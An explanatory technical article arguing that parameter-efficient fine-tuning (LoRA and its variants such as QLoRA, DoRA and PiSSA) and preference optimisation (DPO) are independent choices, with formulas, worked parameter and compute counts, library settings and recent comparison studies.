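# Parameter-efficient fine-tuning and preference optimisation: two separate choices in training a language model

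## What are the two choices, and why are they mistaken for alternatives?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. It involves choosing which of the model's numbers, or parameters, to train and what the training should achieve. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT), of which low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is the best-known method, freezes most of the model and trains a small set of parameters. Preference optimisation, of which direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best-known method, trains a model to make responses that people prefer more probable than responses they like less. A developer can use both LoRA and DPO, either one or neither, so it is a mistake to treat them as alternatives.

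### What a training run adjusts

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Its predictions depend on its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and $\theta$ stands for the whole list of them. Given a prompt $x$, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a complete response $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. A product of hundreds of such factors is minute, so practitioners add logarithms instead:

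$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.09 and log-probability about −2.41. A log-probability closer to zero means a more likely response. The letter $\pi$ comes from reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. In RL, a *policy* is a probability distribution over possible actions. A language model's action is its response, so "policy" means the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

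Training lowers a number called the loss. For each weight, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent moves each trainable weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the gradient on the next batch of data, and repeats. The learning rate sets the size of the step.

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous text collection, and the result is a base model. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, and has historically taken less computation. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026), a plain-language overview for engineers, reports that pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. For its successor, InstructGPT, the supervised stage of post-training took 4.9 and the reinforcement learning stage took 60.

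That supervised stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), has the simplest objective. A dataset $\mathcal{D}$ pairs prompts with example responses, and the loss is the negative log-probability of those responses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If training raises the probability of the middle token in the example above from 0.2 to 0.4, the loss on that response falls from 2.41 to 1.71. The sum includes only the response tokens. Thinking Machines Lab's *Loss Functions*, part of the documentation for its training service Tinker, shows the usual way to do this, which is to give every prompt position weight zero and every response position weight one. The model then learns to answer prompts rather than write them.

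Nothing in the SFT loss marks a response as bad. Preference data can do this by pairing two responses to the same prompt and marking one as preferred. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), a comparison of data sources for post-training, builds its SFT dataset from the preferred responses in its preference pairs, then runs DPO on the complete pairs, showing how closely related the two objectives can be. The DPO loss falls as the policy widens the gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected responses, relative to the same gap in a frozen reference model. RL maximises the expected reward of responses that the policy itself generates. The reward may come from a second network fitted to human preferences (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) or from a program that checks the answer.

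Most of these objectives also hold the policy near the reference model, and the standard measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Suppose only two responses are possible and the reference model gives each a probability of one half. A policy that gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has a KL divergence of about 0.37 from the reference, while a policy identical to the reference has a divergence of zero. Swapping the two distributions in the first case gives about 0.51, so their order matters. RLHF maximises reward minus a multiple $\beta$ of this divergence. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced DPO, this penalty keeps the policy where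 the reward model is still accurate and stops it collapsing onto a few high-reward answers.

### The distinction, stated formally

Let $\theta_0$ be the weights at the start of fine-tuning and $\phi$ the numbers that training actually adjusts. The weights in use are then

$$\theta(\phi) = \theta_0 + \Delta(\phi)$$

and training looks for

$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathcal{L}(\theta(\phi)).$$

The parameterisation is the choice of $\phi$ and of the function $\Delta$ that turns $\phi$ into a change of weights. The objective is the choice of $\mathcal{L}$. In full fine-tuning, $\phi$ has one entry per weight and $\Delta(\phi) = \phi$. If a developer freezes everything except the last two layers, $\phi$ has entries only for those layers, and $\Delta$ sets the changes to all other weights to zero. In LoRA, $\phi$ consists of pairs of thin matrices whose products are the changes to the frozen weight matrices.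 For methods that insert new layers, $\theta$ has to include the weights of those layers. None of these definitions involves examples, preferences or rewards, and the losses depend on the weights only through the probabilities that the model assigns.

In the paper that introduced LoRA, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) write the change in weights as a function of a much smaller set of parameters and optimise over that set. They used ordinary language modelling as their motivating case but described the method as "agnostic to training objective". LoRA predates DPO by two years, so they can hardly have meant it as a competitor.

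The chain rule shows where the two choices meet in a single training step:

$$\nabla_\phi \mathcal{L} = J_\Delta(\phi)^{\top}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$$

The right-hand factor, the gradient with respect to all the weights, comes from the objective and the data. The matrix $J_\Delta$, which holds the derivatives of $\Delta$, comes from the parameterisation and selects the part of the gradient that $\phi$ can act on. LoRA software computes the product without storing the full gradient.

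A developer can choose $\Delta$ and $\mathcal{L}$ separately, but the effect of one may still depend on the other. LoRA can reach only some of the weight settings that full fine-tuning can reach, so its lowest possible training loss is never below that of full fine-tuning. Whether the gap is large or negligible may well depend on which loss is used, and experiments are needed to find out.

### Every combination exists

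Researchers have combined both parameterisations, full fine-tuning and LoRA, with each of the three objectives, SFT, DPO and RL. In *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article published by Thinking Machines Lab, John Schulman and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with LoRA under both SFT and RL. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to give chat models a persona, such as sarcastic or loving, first with DPO and then with SFT. The 8- and 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 models were trained using full fine-tuning with DPO. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) examined their public checkpoints in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, along with that of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by RL straight from a base model. DeepSeek used full fine-tuning throughout, as *Structure Over Scale* (2026)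 also notes.

| | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full fine-tuning** | Llama 3 models on the Tülu 3 instruction data (Thinking Machines Lab) | Tülu 3, 8B and 70B (Mukherjee and colleagues) | DeepSeek-R1-Zero (Mukherjee and colleagues) |
| **LoRA** | Persona training, later stage, rank 64 (Maiya and colleagues) | Persona training, earlier stage, rank 64 (Maiya and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems, ranks down to 1 (Thinking Machines Lab) |

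(The rank is the inner dimension of the LoRA matrices and sets how many numbers LoRA trains.)

The persona experiment is a clear example of changing the objective while keeping the parameterisation constant. Both stages use the same rank, scaling factor, batch size and learning rate. The loss in the DPO stage is not purely DPO, since Maiya and colleagues added a small SFT term on the preferred responses and a KL penalty. This is still only a choice of objective, since $\mathcal{L}$ can be a weighted sum of several losses, and $\Delta$ is unchanged.

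*Ada-RS* (2026), a study of when a model should reason before answering, likewise used one LoRA configuration for SFT, DPO and an RL method called DAPO. The learning rate was $5\times10^{-4}$ for SFT, $5\times10^{-5}$ for DPO and $5\times10^{-6}$ for DAPO. The researchers did not tune these values extensively, so they may not be optimal, but they suggest that settings which suit one objective may not suit another.

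Training objectives can also be combined. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model trained with SFT, then DPO, then RL with checkable rewards, and reports gains at each stage.

People also tend to make the two choices for different reasons. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) tests whether a model trained for safety stays safe when later training rewards helpfulness, so it applies DPO to safety, to helpfulness, to one after the other, or to both together. It uses LoRA "due to computational constraints". The experiment varied LoRA rank and training objective independently, crossing two ranks with five such training sequences, four models, two evaluators, two values of $\beta$ and three random seeds, for 480 combinations in all.

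### Where the confusion comes from

The two choices are mistaken for alternatives partly because LoRA and DPO are both called fine-tuning methods. Even writers who know the difference introduce them as a pair. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (Feng and Yang, 2026) presents them as "two widely used approaches" to adapting models efficiently, though its experiment correctly varies the objective and the parameterisation separately, in a two-by-two grid.

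Guides also list them together. Türkoğlu has a table of four post-training methods: supervised instruction tuning, RLHF, DPO and QLoRA, a variant of LoRA that stores the frozen model in compressed form. One column gives the supervision each method needs. The entry for DPO is pairs of preferred and rejected responses, which the method does require. The entry for QLoRA names the datasets its inventors used in their chatbot experiments, but QLoRA requires no particular kind of supervision. Türkoğlu correctly writes beside the table that memory-efficient fine-tuning "addresses a different constraint from preference training".

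The word "parameterization" can also cause confusion. Rafailov and colleagues say DPO uses a new parameterization of the reward model. They mean that one can rewrite the reward as a function of the policy's own probabilities, so DPO needs no separate reward network. This does not determine which weights training may change, and DPO in its plain form can update all of them.

DPO and LoRA are also mistaken for alternatives because both are promoted as ways to save computing resources, but they save them relative to different baselines. DPO is compared with RLHF by reinforcement learning, which fits a reward model and then repeatedly samples fresh responses during training. DPO removes the reward model and the sampling loop. It still needs the reference model, and it takes at least as much computation as SFT because each example has two responses to process. LoRA is compared with full fine-tuning,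 which normally stores a gradient for every weight, plus the running averages that the optimiser keeps for it, often at higher numerical precision than the weights themselves. Thinking Machines Lab gives this as the reason that full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many accelerator chips as generating text from the same model. LoRA keeps gradients and optimiser state only for its small matrices. A developer who switches from RLHF to DPO but still updates every weight saves the memory used by the reward model, but still has to store all the gradients. The two methods save resources in different parts of training, so a developer who uses both gets both savings.

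### Separate settings in software

The two choices are easy to tell apart in current training libraries because each has its own setting. In TRL, a widely used Hugging Face library, the trainer class sets the objective, and the optional `peft_config` argument sets the adapter, the small set of trained parameters kept separate from the frozen model. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines results, uses the same argument to pass a rank-256 LoRA configuration to `SFTTrainer` and a rank-1 configuration to `GRPOTrainer`, which runs a form of RL. Hugging Face's *PEFT Integration* also covers using QLoRA and prompt tuning with TRL's trainers.

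PyTorch's *Direct Preference Optimization* documents two DPO recipes in the torchtune library, one for LoRA and one for full fine-tuning. A separate `loss` option replaces the DPO loss with a related one without changing the LoRA set-up. In Tinker, users make the two choices at different times. In a Thinking Machines Lab tutorial, the user first creates a LoRA training client with rank 16, then runs an SFT loss and several RL losses on that client, naming each loss in the call.

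Commercial services follow the same pattern. AWS's *Customizing Amazon Nova models on SageMaker AI* lists SFT, DPO and reinforcement fine-tuning, with full-rank and LoRA options. For DPO, AWS labels the two versions "Full-rank DPO" and "LoRA DPO" and recommends LoRA for most uses. The most complete example is a table in the documentation of LLaMA Factory, an open-source toolkit. It sets eight training approaches, from pretraining to several preference losses, against six parameterisations, and all 48 cells are ticked. A tick means only that the code supports the combination, which may still train poorly.

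### Two more choices: data source and optimiser

A training run involves at least two other decisions that people treat as part of the objective or the parameterisation. One is where the training responses come from. They may be on-policy, sampled from the current model, or off-policy, written by people, another model or an earlier version of the same model. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) organises the whole field around this distinction.

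The choice of objective does not determine where the training data comes from. In the DPO stage of their persona training, Maiya and colleagues took the preferred responses from a different, larger model instructed to play the persona, and the rejected ones from the model being trained. For the SFT stage, they used 12,000 transcripts that the model being trained had generated after DPO. So an SFT run can learn from a model's own output and a DPO run from another model's, although many people would guess the reverse. *Human or Synthetic?* varies the source and amount of annotated data while keeping LoRA and the SFT-then-DPO sequence fixed. RL allows less choice of data source because its usual algorithms need responses from the current policy or a recent copy of it.

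The optimiser is the rule that converts gradients into steps. Adam is the usual one, and it keeps two running averages for every trainable number. Others, such as GaLore and BAdam, are designed to save memory while still training the full weights, so they appear in the same lists as LoRA. An example configuration in LLaMA Factory's *Tuning algorithms* sets the objective with `stage: sft`, the parameterisation with `finetuning_type: full` and the optimiser with `use_badam: true`, each on its own line. A developer can change the optimiser under either parameterisation, for instance by replacing Adam with another general-purpose rule, but *Tuning algorithms* warns against combining LoRA with GaLore or BAdam in that software.

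## Which weights can a training run change?

Nearly all the weights of a large language model are in a stack of Transformer layers, which share the same design. The methods below differ in which parts of this layer they change and what they add to it. Each layer has two main parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), also called a feed-forward network. In attention, the matrices $W_q$, $W_k$ and $W_v$ turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The layer compares a token's query with the keys of that token and the ones before it, averages their values, weighted by how well their keys match the query, and passes the result through a fourth matrix, $W_o$. The MLP processes each token separately. It expands the token's vector, applies a simple nonlinear function and shrinks the vector back to its original size, using two weight matrices in older models and three in most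 recent ones. A skip connection adds each part's input to its output, and normalisation layers keep the vectors at a steady scale.

From here on, $x$ is the vector that enters a weight matrix $W$, no longer a prompt, and $h$ is the vector that comes out. *Adapters* (2023), which describes a software library for parameter-efficient methods, defines the whole family without specifying a loss, so a developer who has picked one of these methods still has to decide what the model should learn.

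### Full fine-tuning and frozen layers

In full fine-tuning the forward pass is

$$h = (W + \Delta W)\,x$$

where every entry of $\Delta W$ can change independently. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 entries, and training adjusts all of them. The result is a complete new model for each task. Hu and colleagues put the size of one copy of GPT-3 at 350 GB, so a hundred fine-tuned versions would take up 35 TB.

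The simplest way to train fewer weights is to freeze the lower layers and train only the top few. Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, tried this with BERT, a Transformer from 2018, on 17 text classification datasets, choosing the best number of layers for each. Average accuracy was 74.0%, against 73.7% for full fine-tuning, but this still meant training 52.9% of the weights on average. On GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tasks, accuracy fell steeply as they trained fewer layers.

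### Bottleneck adapters

Houlsby and colleagues proposed leaving every original weight alone and inserting small new layers. Each of these bottleneck adapters squeezes a vector of size $d$ down to a much smaller size $m$, applies a nonlinear function $f$, expands it back to size $d$, and adds the result to what came in:

$$h' = h + W_{\text{up}}\, f(W_{\text{down}}\, h + b_1) + b_2$$

Each Transformer layer gets two adapters, one after attention and one after the MLP, both placed before the skip connection. An adapter has $2md + d + m$ parameters. With $d = 1{,}024$ and $m = 64$ that is 132,160, so the 48 adapters in the 24-layer version of BERT have about 6.3 million parameters, roughly 2% of the model. The projection matrices start near zero, so $h' \approx h$ and the model's behaviour is almost unchanged at first. Houlsby and colleagues found that training could fail if $h'$ started too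 far from $h$.

Adapters scored 79.6 on GLUE with $m = 64$ for every task and 80.0 with $m$ chosen separately for each task, compared with 80.4 for full fine-tuning. The adapter runs also trained the normalisation parameters and a final classification layer.

The drawback is that adapters slow the model down in use. They have few parameters, but the hardware must run them in sequence with the existing layers, and their nonlinear function means they cannot be merged into the neighbouring matrices. Hu and colleagues timed GPT-2 medium on a single 128-token input. A forward pass took 19.8 milliseconds without adapters, 23.9 with one per layer and 25.8 with two. With a batch of 32 longer inputs, the slowdown was only 2 to 3%, because the hardware had enough work to run in parallel. Two adapters per layer may be unnecessary. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to parameter-efficient methods,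 cites a finding by Pfeiffer and colleagues that one performs about as well.

### Prompt tuning and prefix tuning

Another approach trains extra input in place of extra layers. Prompt tuning puts $k$ trained vectors in front of the vectors for the user's tokens. If the rows of $X$ are the token vectors, the first layer receives

$$\begin{bmatrix} P \\ X \end{bmatrix}, \qquad P \in \mathbb{R}^{k \times d}$$

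The rows of $P$ behave like words at the start of the prompt, except that they need not match any word in the vocabulary. Twenty such vectors of size 4,096 come to 81,920 trained numbers for the entire model. Prefix tuning does something similar inside every attention layer, by adding trained keys $P_K$ and values $P_V$ to those computed from the text:

$$\text{Attention}(q) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q\,[P_K; K]^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)[P_V; V]$$

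where $d_h$ is the size of a key. No original weight changes under either method.

Trained vectors take up space that the text could have used. Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026) point out in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* that these vectors lengthen the context and enlarge the cache of keys and values that a model keeps while it generates. The vectors also don't directly adapt the MLP, where researchers often suspect that models store facts. Hu and colleagues had trouble optimising prefix tuning and found that adding trained parameters sometimes made the results worse.

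### Rescaling vectors and normalisation

IA³ trains only multipliers. It scales the keys, the values and the inner activations of the MLP, one number per entry:

$$h = l \odot (Wx)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $l$ starts as a vector of ones. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, $l$ has 4,096 entries. Since $l \odot (Wx)$ equals $\text{diag}(l)\,W x$, a developer can multiply each row of $W$ by the matching entry of $l$ after training and then discard $l$, so IA³ adds no delay when the model runs. IA³ can strengthen or weaken the features that $W$ already computes, but it cannot add new ones.

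Normalisation-only tuning uses multipliers that the model already has. A normalisation layer subtracts the mean $\mu$ of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a learned gain $g$ and offset $b$:

$$y = g \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + b$$

Training only $g$ and $b$ changes $2d$ numbers per normalisation layer. Houlsby and colleagues tested this as a baseline and concluded that it was not enough for good performance.

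### LoRA

LoRA keeps $W$ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA, \qquad h = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r} B(Ax)$$

If $W$ takes $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs to $d_{\text{out}}$ outputs, then $A$ has $r$ rows and $d_{\text{in}}$ columns, and $B$ has $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and $r$ columns. The rank $r$ is usually small, and $\alpha$ is a constant that the developer chooses. One can also write the product as a sum of $r$ simple pieces:

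$$BA = \sum_{i=1}^{r} b_i a_i^{\top}$$

The $i$-th piece measures how far the input points along $a_i$ (a row of $A$) and moves the output by that amount along $b_i$ (a column of $B$). With $r = 16$, fine-tuning can change how this matrix responds to 16 directions of input. Any input at right angles to all of them gives the same output as before.

The number of trained parameters is $r(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 16 that is

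$$16 \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096) = 131{,}072$$

against 16,777,216 for full fine-tuning, or 0.78%. The saving disappears at rank 2,048, where LoRA trains as many numbers as the matrix contains. A bottleneck adapter with $m = 16$ on vectors of this size would have the same 131,072 weights plus a few thousand biases. LoRA differs in having no nonlinear function between its two matrices and in running alongside $W$, not after it.

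Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$. The product is then zero, so the first forward pass is exactly that of the pretrained model. To see why only one of the matrices can start at zero, let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the full weight matrix. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial B} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\, G A^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\, B^{\top} G$$

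When $B$ starts at zero and $A$ is random, the gradient for $A$ is zero but the gradient for $B$ is not, so $B$ changes on the first step and $A$ can change on the second. If both started at zero, both gradients would be zero and neither matrix would ever change. Starting with $A$ at zero and $B$ random would also avoid this problem, but *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hayou and colleagues found the usual choice of $B = 0$ better and less sensitive to the learning rate.

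The same equations show how much of the objective reaches the weights. After one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, full fine-tuning has changed $W$ by $-\eta G$, while LoRA has changed it by

$$-\eta \left(\frac{\alpha}{r}\right)^{2} G A^{\top} A$$

The matrix $A^{\top}A$ has rank $r$, so multiplying $G$ by it discards everything in $G$ outside the $r$ directions that the rows of $A$ happen to span. Hao and colleagues therefore describe LoRA as a gradient compressor.

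Dividing by $r$ makes it easier to change the rank without retuning everything else. Thinking Machines Lab explain that each of the $r$ pieces receives the same expected update on the first step, so $\frac{1}{r}BA$ is an average whose expected value does not depend on $r$. Their learning curves for different ranks were so similar early in training that they suspected a bug was making the software ignore the rank setting.

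### Merging adapters and sharing a model

Because LoRA's update is a matrix of the same shape as $W$, a developer can compute $W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ once after training and save the result. The merged model has the same structure as the original and runs at the same speed. Subtracting the update restores $W$, and adding a different update then switches the model to another task.

Leaving the adapters unmerged has a different advantage. For GPT-3 at rank 4, with LoRA on only the query and value matrices, Hu and colleagues saved an adapter of about 35 MB. A hundred of them plus one shared base model take up about 354 GB, against the 35 TB for a hundred full copies. A server can also handle requests for different adapters in the same batch. It multiplies all the inputs by the shared $W$, then adds to each the thin product for its own adapter:

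$$h_j = W x_j + \frac{\alpha}{r} B_{k(j)} A_{k(j)}\, x_j$$

where $k(j)$ is the adapter that request $j$ uses. The products with $A$ and $B$ cost a little extra computation for every token. Thinking Machines Lab note that vLLM and SGLang, two widely used inference engines, support this. A provider with one heavily used fine-tuned model would probably merge it, and one with thousands of customers who each have an adapter would not.

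### Which layers to adapt

LoRA can adapt any weight matrix, and the choice of matrices affects the results. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention weights, partly for simplicity, and left the MLP weights to future work. Many later researchers copied this choice, which seems to have been a mistake.

In Thinking Machines Lab's tests on Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA on the MLP alone at rank 128 (0.24 billion parameters) reached a clearly lower loss than LoRA on attention alone at rank 256 (0.25 billion). Adapting attention as well as the MLP brought no further gain. The pattern was the same for a mixture-of-experts model, which has many alternative MLPs in each layer and uses a few of them for each token. It also held on a small reasoning dataset and in RL on mathematics problems, so it does not seem specific to one objective. In the QLoRA paper, adapting attention alone was also the worst option,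 but adapting both attention and the MLP beat adapting the MLP alone.

Thinking Machines Lab's tentative explanation is that a small amount of fine-tuning depends mostly on the gradients of the layers with the most parameters. These are the MLP layers, so LoRA would have to cover them to imitate full fine-tuning. A parameter count is therefore of little use without a list of the matrices adapted. If an experiment finds LoRA inferior with attention-only adapters, the cause may be where the adapters were placed rather than LoRA itself.

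### Compute per step

Training fewer parameters does not cut computation in proportion. Take a square matrix with $N$ rows and columns and count multiply-add operations per token, as Thinking Machines Lab do. Full fine-tuning performs three products of equal size:

1. The forward pass computes $h = Wx$, which takes $N^2$ operations.
2. The backward pass computes the gradient for the input, $W^{\top}\bar h$, so that earlier layers can learn. Here $\bar h$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $h$. This takes another $N^2$.
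3. The backward pass also computes the gradient for the weights, $\bar h x^{\top}$, for a third $N^2$.

LoRA still needs the first two, because the signal must pass through the frozen matrix in both directions. It skips the third. In exchange it must run all three steps for $A$ and for $B$, each of which has $NR$ entries at rank $R$, so each costs $3NR$. The totals are

$$\text{full: } 3N^2, \qquad \text{LoRA: } 2N^2 + 6NR, \qquad \text{ratio: } \frac{2}{3} + \frac{2R}{N}$$

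With $N = 4{,}096$ and $R = 16$, the ratio is 0.674, so LoRA needs about two-thirds of the computation of full fine-tuning, although it trains only 0.78% of the parameters. Above a rank of about 683, one-sixth of $N$, LoRA needs more computation than full fine-tuning. The count excludes the comparison of queries with keys, which requires the same computation under both methods and makes up a larger share of the total for long texts.

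He and colleagues write that LoRA adds computation in training as well as in use, "contrary to popular belief". This is correct for the forward pass, which grows from $N^2$ to $N^2 + 2NR$. It is correct for a whole training step only if the software also computes the gradient for the frozen weights, which is unnecessary. Hu and colleagues' measurements on GPT-3 also support the two-thirds figure. Throughput rose from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens per second per chip, which is about 25% less time per token. The gain could well be smaller for a small model on a single chip, because many tiny matrix products use the hardware inefficiently.

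The first two steps also explain why prompt tuning takes much more compute to train than its parameter count suggests. Its trained vectors are at the model's input, so gradients have to travel back through every layer to reach them.

### Variants of LoRA

QLoRA changes how the computer stores $W$. It compresses the frozen weights to a few bits each, typically four, and expands them temporarily whenever a layer needs them:

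$$h = \text{expand}(W_{\text{4-bit}})\,x + \frac{\alpha}{r} BAx$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ keep their normal precision. Compression introduces small errors in $W$, but the adapter is trained with those errors present, so it can partly compensate for them. According to Li and colleagues, this makes it possible to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on one 48 GB chip.

DoRA separates how long each column of the weight matrix is from where it points. The column $(3, 4)$, for instance, has length 5 and direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. DoRA trains the lengths directly, as a vector $m$, and uses LoRA for the directions:

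$$W' = m \odot \frac{W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA}{\lVert W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA \rVert_c}$$

The denominator is the length of each column, and $m$ starts at the column lengths of $W$, so $W' = W$ initially. DoRA's inventors had noticed that large changes of length tend to accompany large changes of direction under LoRA, whereas the correlation is slightly negative under full fine-tuning. Rescaling every column can change the matrix in more than $r$ directions, so the total change is no longer low-rank. DoRA has to build the full adapted matrix during training, and in a test by He and colleagues on an 8-billion-parameter model it used about 75% more memory than LoRA. They add that recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them reduces this extra memory use.

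PiSSA and MiLoRA choose a different starting point, using the singular value decomposition. This rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple pieces in order of size:

$$W = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$$

Each piece takes the part of the input along $v_i$, multiplies it by the singular value $s_i$, and outputs it along $u_i$. The $v_i$ are at right angles to one another, and so are the $u_i$; both sets are called singular vectors. The sum of the first $r$ pieces is the best rank-$r$ approximation to $W$. For example, a matrix that triples the first coordinate of its input and leaves the second alone has singular values 3 and 1, and its best rank-1 approximation triples the first coordinate and sets the second to zero.

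PiSSA puts the $r$ largest pieces into $B$ and $A$ and trains those, on the theory that they matter most. MiLoRA takes the $r$ smallest, to leave the model's main knowledge undisturbed. In both, $B_0$ has columns $\sqrt{s_i}\,u_i$ and $A_0$ has rows $\sqrt{s_i}\,v_i^{\top}$. Since $B_0A_0$ is not zero, the method subtracts it from the frozen matrix (with the scaling factor set to 1):

$$h = (W - B_0A_0)\,x + BAx$$

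The model still starts out unchanged, but the adapter can no longer be added directly to the original $W$. The overall change to $W$ is $BA - B_0A_0$, with rank up to $2r$, so anyone serving many PiSSA adapters from one base model also has to keep or recompute $B_0A_0$.

LoRA+ and rsLoRA keep LoRA's matrices and change the scaling. LoRA+ gives $B$ a higher learning rate than $A$, 16 times higher in the version that He and colleagues describe. This is strictly a change to the optimiser, since training can reach the same weights as with LoRA. rsLoRA replaces $\alpha/r$ with $\alpha/\sqrt{r}$, which at any single rank is the same as using LoRA with a larger $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 32$, the factor at rank 256 becomes 2 instead of 0.125. The argument for rsLoRA is that the update would otherwise shrink as the rank grows. This seems to contradict Thinking Machines Lab's argument for $1/r$ because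 the two arguments assume different optimisers. Under plain gradient descent, the scaling factor enters twice, once in the output and once in the gradient for $B$, so its square has to cancel $r$. Adam normalises the size of each step, so the factor enters only once and has to cancel $r$ itself.

Some other variants train fewer parameters or distribute them differently among the matrices. LoRA-FA freezes $A$ at its random values and trains only $B$. VeRA freezes both matrices and trains two vectors that rescale their outputs. AdaLoRA writes the update as $P\Lambda Q$, where $\Lambda$ is diagonal, and sets unimportant entries of $\Lambda$ to zero during training so that some matrices end up with higher rank than others. MiSS trains one small matrix, starting at zero, and expands it to the size of $W$. LoRA-XS and TinyLoRA train even fewer parameters. The table gives the number of trained parameters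 for one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, at rank 16 where a rank applies.

| Method | Output | Starting values | Trained numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | $(W + \Delta W)x$ | $\Delta W = 0$ | 16,777,216 |
| DoRA | $W'x$, with lengths and directions separate | $m$ = column lengths, $B = 0$ | 135,168 |
| AdaLoRA | $Wx + P\Lambda Qx$ | $\Lambda = 0$ | 131,088 |
| LoRA | $Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$ | $A$ random, $B = 0$ | 131,072 |
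| rsLoRA | $Wx + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt r}BAx$ | $A$ random, $B = 0$ | 131,072 |
| PiSSA | $(W - B_0A_0)x + BAx$ | largest singular pieces | 131,072 |
| MiLoRA | $(W - B_0A_0)x + BAx$ | smallest singular pieces | 131,072 |
| LoRA-FA | $Wx + BAx$ | $A$ random and frozen, $B = 0$ | 65,536 |
| VeRA | $Wx + \Lambda_b B \Lambda_d A x$ | $A$, $B$ random and frozen, $\Lambda_b = 0$ | 4,112 |
| IA³ | $l \odot Wx$ | $l = 1$ | 4,096 |

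In two LoRA variants, the parameterisation and the objective are slightly less separate. AdaLoRA adds a penalty to the loss that keeps the columns of $P$ and the rows of $Q$ close to perpendicular. LoRA-GA initialises $A$ and $B$ using the singular vectors of the loss gradient on some training data, so their starting values differ between SFT and DPO. Even so, AdaLoRA's penalty concerns only the form of the adapter, and the user must still choose a loss before LoRA-GA can compute the starting values.

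### How the variants compare once tuned

Papers that introduce LoRA variants often report large gains over LoRA. Three studies from 2026 suggest that most of these gains come from comparing a new method at good settings with LoRA at poor ones.

In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) found that 46 of 64 earlier papers reported results at a single fixed learning rate. They then compared LoRA with nine variants, tuning the learning rate for each. On a 0.6-billion-parameter model at rank 128, the best and worst of the ten methods were 0.84 percentage points apart in mathematics. With four of the variants on larger models, up to 13 billion parameters, the gaps in mathematics and code stayed below two points. However, the best learning rates differed widely. PiSSA's was about ten times lower than LoRA's, and its loss curved about ten times more sharply at the starting point.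 A sharply curved loss calls for smaller steps, so a comparison at one shared rate would favour whichever method that rate happened to suit.

He and colleagues tested 20 LoRA variants in over 3,000 experiments and came to much the same conclusion. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the best variant, LoRA+, scored 75.59% and LoRA scored 75.51%. At the lowest learning rate they tried, LoRA-GA scored 64.06% and LoRA 52.82%. They attribute this gap to LoRA's very small initial gradients, which result from $B$ starting at zero. Variants with larger initial gradients learn more when the learning rate is too low or the run too short, but lose this advantage at proper settings. The experiments used one random seed, so differences of a fraction of a point don't show which method is better.

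Batch size, the number of examples per step, can mislead in the same way. PiSSA and MiLoRA take opposite approaches to choosing which singular vectors to train, yet both papers claimed improvements on what looked like the same benchmarks. In *Beware of the Batch Size*, Lee and Lee (2026) reran both methods on Llama 2 7B. PiSSA did better with large batches and MiLoRA with small ones, and the MiLoRA paper had used smaller batches than the PiSSA paper. With each method at its best batch size, LoRA beat both in mathematics.

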